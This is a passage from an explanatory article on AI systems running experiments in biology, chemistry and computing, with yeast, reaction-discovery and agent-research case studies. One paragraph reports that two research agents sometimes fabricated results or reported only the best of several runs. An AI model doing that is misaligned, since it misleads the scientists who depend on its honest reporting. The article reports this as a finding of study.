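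The system had also predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the results did not support the proposed mechanism. The researchers put the new chemical measurements back into the system, and a statistical program ranked other substances that might explain resistance to the acid. The ranking pointed to aminoadipate, which is involved in processing the amino acid lysine. In a further experiment, growth under formic acid improved by about 7% for each additional millimole of aminoadipate per liter. The researchers say nobody had demonstrated this effect before.

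The literature supplied the original relationships, but the clue about aminoadipate came from measurements that did not exist until the first experiment had failed. People still chose the subject, set the safety limits, carried sample plates between machines and refilled supplies. The finding is modest, since it concerns one substance that partly protects one kind of microbe, but the system gained information from its environment and used it to form a better hypothesis.

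The system also avoided an unnecessary experiment by checking its own records. It proposed that another amino acid, proline, would help yeast resist formic acid. But the researchers had already used proline for comparison in an earlier test, and the stored results contradicted the idea.

### An AI system's choice of reaction

Molecule.one, a Polish company, has built an automated chemistry laboratory meant mainly for AI systems to use. Its software, Maria, turns research ideas into large sets of small reactions, has robots run them and analyzes the products.

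In June 2026, Molecule.one and OpenAI reported a project in which GPT-5.4 chose the subject. The model proposed adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant, to a version of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that drug chemists use to bond carbon to nitrogen. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that Maria ran 10,080 reactions. The average yield, the share of the maximum possible product that a reaction makes, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%.

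OpenAI says that people designed the prompts, selected proposals, corrected some plans and helped in the laboratory. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand, at a larger scale, with 14 pairs of starting compounds, and TEMPO improved the yield for 11 of them. Molecule.one searched a standard chemistry database for earlier work, and four outside chemists judged the result new enough to publish. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, described the use of TEMPO in this reaction as "underexplored", which suggests the literature already contained some hints. The main new information was how widely adding TEMPO helps.

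Molecule.one's next project, with Google, gave the AI more freedom. On 2 October 2026, the researchers asked Gemini 4 Argon and Maria to find a promising direction of their own, such as a valuable reagent that would make a new reaction possible. They also asked for a "one-pot" method, in which every step happens in a single container.

Within three days, the system produced a detailed plan to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the carbon atoms on either side could bond directly. Many drugs contain structures of this kind. Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, and human chemists adjusted the plan before the robots began.

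At first, the robots made some promising intermediate products, but almost none of the reactions removed the nitrogen. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in nearly all 384 experiments reacted badly with each other. Neither they nor the AI had noticed this beforehand, 张 reports. But one experiment without that combination had worked.

The failures were very weak evidence about whether the idea was right, because the incompatible ingredients would have ruined the experiments either way. In this case, people distinguished a failed experiment from a failed theory, which King lists among the abilities that more autonomous systems will need.

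The plan also shows why many experiments can provide little information if they share a weakness. Suppose any pair of ingredients has a 10% chance of being incompatible. If all 384 experiments use the same pair, they have a 10% chance of all failing for this reason. Splitting them between two unrelated pairs reduces that chance to 1%.

After the chemists ran some checks of their own, Gemini and Maria planned a new set of 96 attempts with a replacement ingredient and other changes. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of them succeeded, as did six of seven one-pot reactions in a final set. By 1 November, the team had shown that the method worked with many starting compounds.

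The project produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogs. Those 39 may still have been made before, because catalogs don't list everything chemists have made. The more important result was the method, which uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialized alternative. The system had proposed it, but the project might have ended with 383 misleading failures if the chemists had not found their cause.

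### When the laboratory is a computer

In computing research, experiments are programs, so an agent can run an entire experiment without robots. The largest study of such agents ran from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. It involved 936 agents from 35 laboratories, and each agent typically took one project from reading the literature to publication. People chose broad themes, models and budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses.

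Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives their average scores out of 10:

| Quality | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigor | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
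| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gap in novelty is small here but very large on another measure from the same study. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether papers are rated on a general impression of novelty or checked for a specific new idea. The scores also come from a language model, and specialists in the field might rate the papers differently.

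The rigor scores need even more caution, because the judges worked from the text, and a paper can describe a careful experiment even if its code contains a serious error. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* reports that in 77 of 156 cases, following up an important criticism by running the code and checking the data reversed the main conclusion. However, the agents often corrected their own claims in public and found substantial errors in papers that people had published.

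*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a smaller but harder test by Peter Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers then scored the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1. They found no novel contribution in either.

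The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but soon abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. Similarly, a bad test could have made a good idea look wrong in the first round of the Molecule.one project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents also stopped with more than half of their budget for using the models unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

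Ideas can also look better before anyone tests them than they do afterward. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes earlier work in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. That advantage disappeared once experts carried out both sets of ideas. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the survey found no later results for this test.

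Access to an environment helps only if a system reports its results honestly. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that both sometimes made up results when an experiment went badly, or ran it several times and reported only the best outcome. Reporting only the best of several runs can make noise look like a discovery, even if every reported number is real.

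### New results from known procedures

King argues that people largely decide in advance which instruments, materials and actions current systems can use, and the terms in which they can state hypotheses. Eve, for example, could choose which compounds to test, but people had already set up the tests. King says such systems rarely invent new experimental technologies or rethink their field's basic concepts. Their experiments are thus mostly new arrangements of known procedures.

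But a known procedure can still produce new information. Measuring how fast yeast grows is routine, yet the effect of aminoadipate wasn't in the literature. Human scientists also do much of their work with standard equipment and methods, so relying on these doesn't by itself distinguish machines from people.

The nitrogen-removal project is a stronger objection, because its result was a procedure. Gemini and Maria combined known chemical steps into a method that other chemists can now use to make compounds. They used equipment that people had chosen and had help at a crucial point, but a new technique in chemistry is often a new combination of steps.

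The study of 936 agents supports King's view more than the laboratory projects do. Someone who wants a new kind of computer experiment can write a different program instead of building an instrument. The agents still tended to study small models and minor variations on existing tests when people gave them no direction. Fixed laboratory equipment can't explain this, so at least part of the limitation seems to come from how the agents choose questions.

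*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own questions and produced five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality as low. In development runs, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the system did. Choosing a better question may therefore depend partly on how people set up the system.

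### Time, noise and replication

Robots save the most time on small, standard tasks. In 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days, heating powders to make inorganic materials. Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* reports that a person usually takes a day or two to do one or two such experiments.

When planning is fast, other steps determine how long a project takes. Maria planned its 384 experiments in half an hour, but the project lasted a month, so planning them instantly would have saved less than a thousandth of the time. Byrski says that existing laboratories are designed around people, and that automating one task often just moves the delay to the next. A wrong command can also waste scarce materials or damage a machine.

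Noise also increases the number of experiments needed. Suppose a treatment improves yeast growth by 7%, but individual measurements typically vary by 10%. The difference between the averages of *n* treated and *n* untreated samples then has a typical error of 10% × √(2/*n*). To make this error half the size of the effect, a laboratory needs about 16 samples of each kind. For an effect half as large, it would need about 65 of each.

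A laboratory that tests many hypotheses will also find effects that aren't there. If all 1,933 Chalmers hypotheses were false and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, testing them all would produce about 97 apparent discoveries. Repeating the positive tests would remove most of these, but a machine can make the same error each time it runs an experiment. King therefore calls for other laboratories to reproduce the results with different equipment. In the TEMPO project, the chemists' repeat experiments supported the general finding, although three of the 14 pairs of compounds showed no improvement.

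A robot can heat a powder reliably, but someone still has to identify the resulting material before it counts as a success, and this is sometimes the difficult part. Early reports on A-Lab said it had made 41 of 58 target materials, while 张 gives the figures as 36 of 57. The original paper has also received an author correction, which is listed in the references of *AI for Science in Space* (2026).

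Machines can now run several kinds of experiment, including reactions in tiny volumes, tests on growing cells and studies done entirely on a computer. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) adds research with human participants. Its agents carried out three cognitive science studies, from idea to written paper, while people launched and monitored the experiments. All these kinds of experiment produce results fairly quickly, and researchers can repeat them many times.

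Vorinostat and ripasudil still need clinical trials for their proposed new uses. Liver scarring and loss of sight usually develop over years, so it might take years to find out whether a drug works, even if a system identified it in an afternoon.
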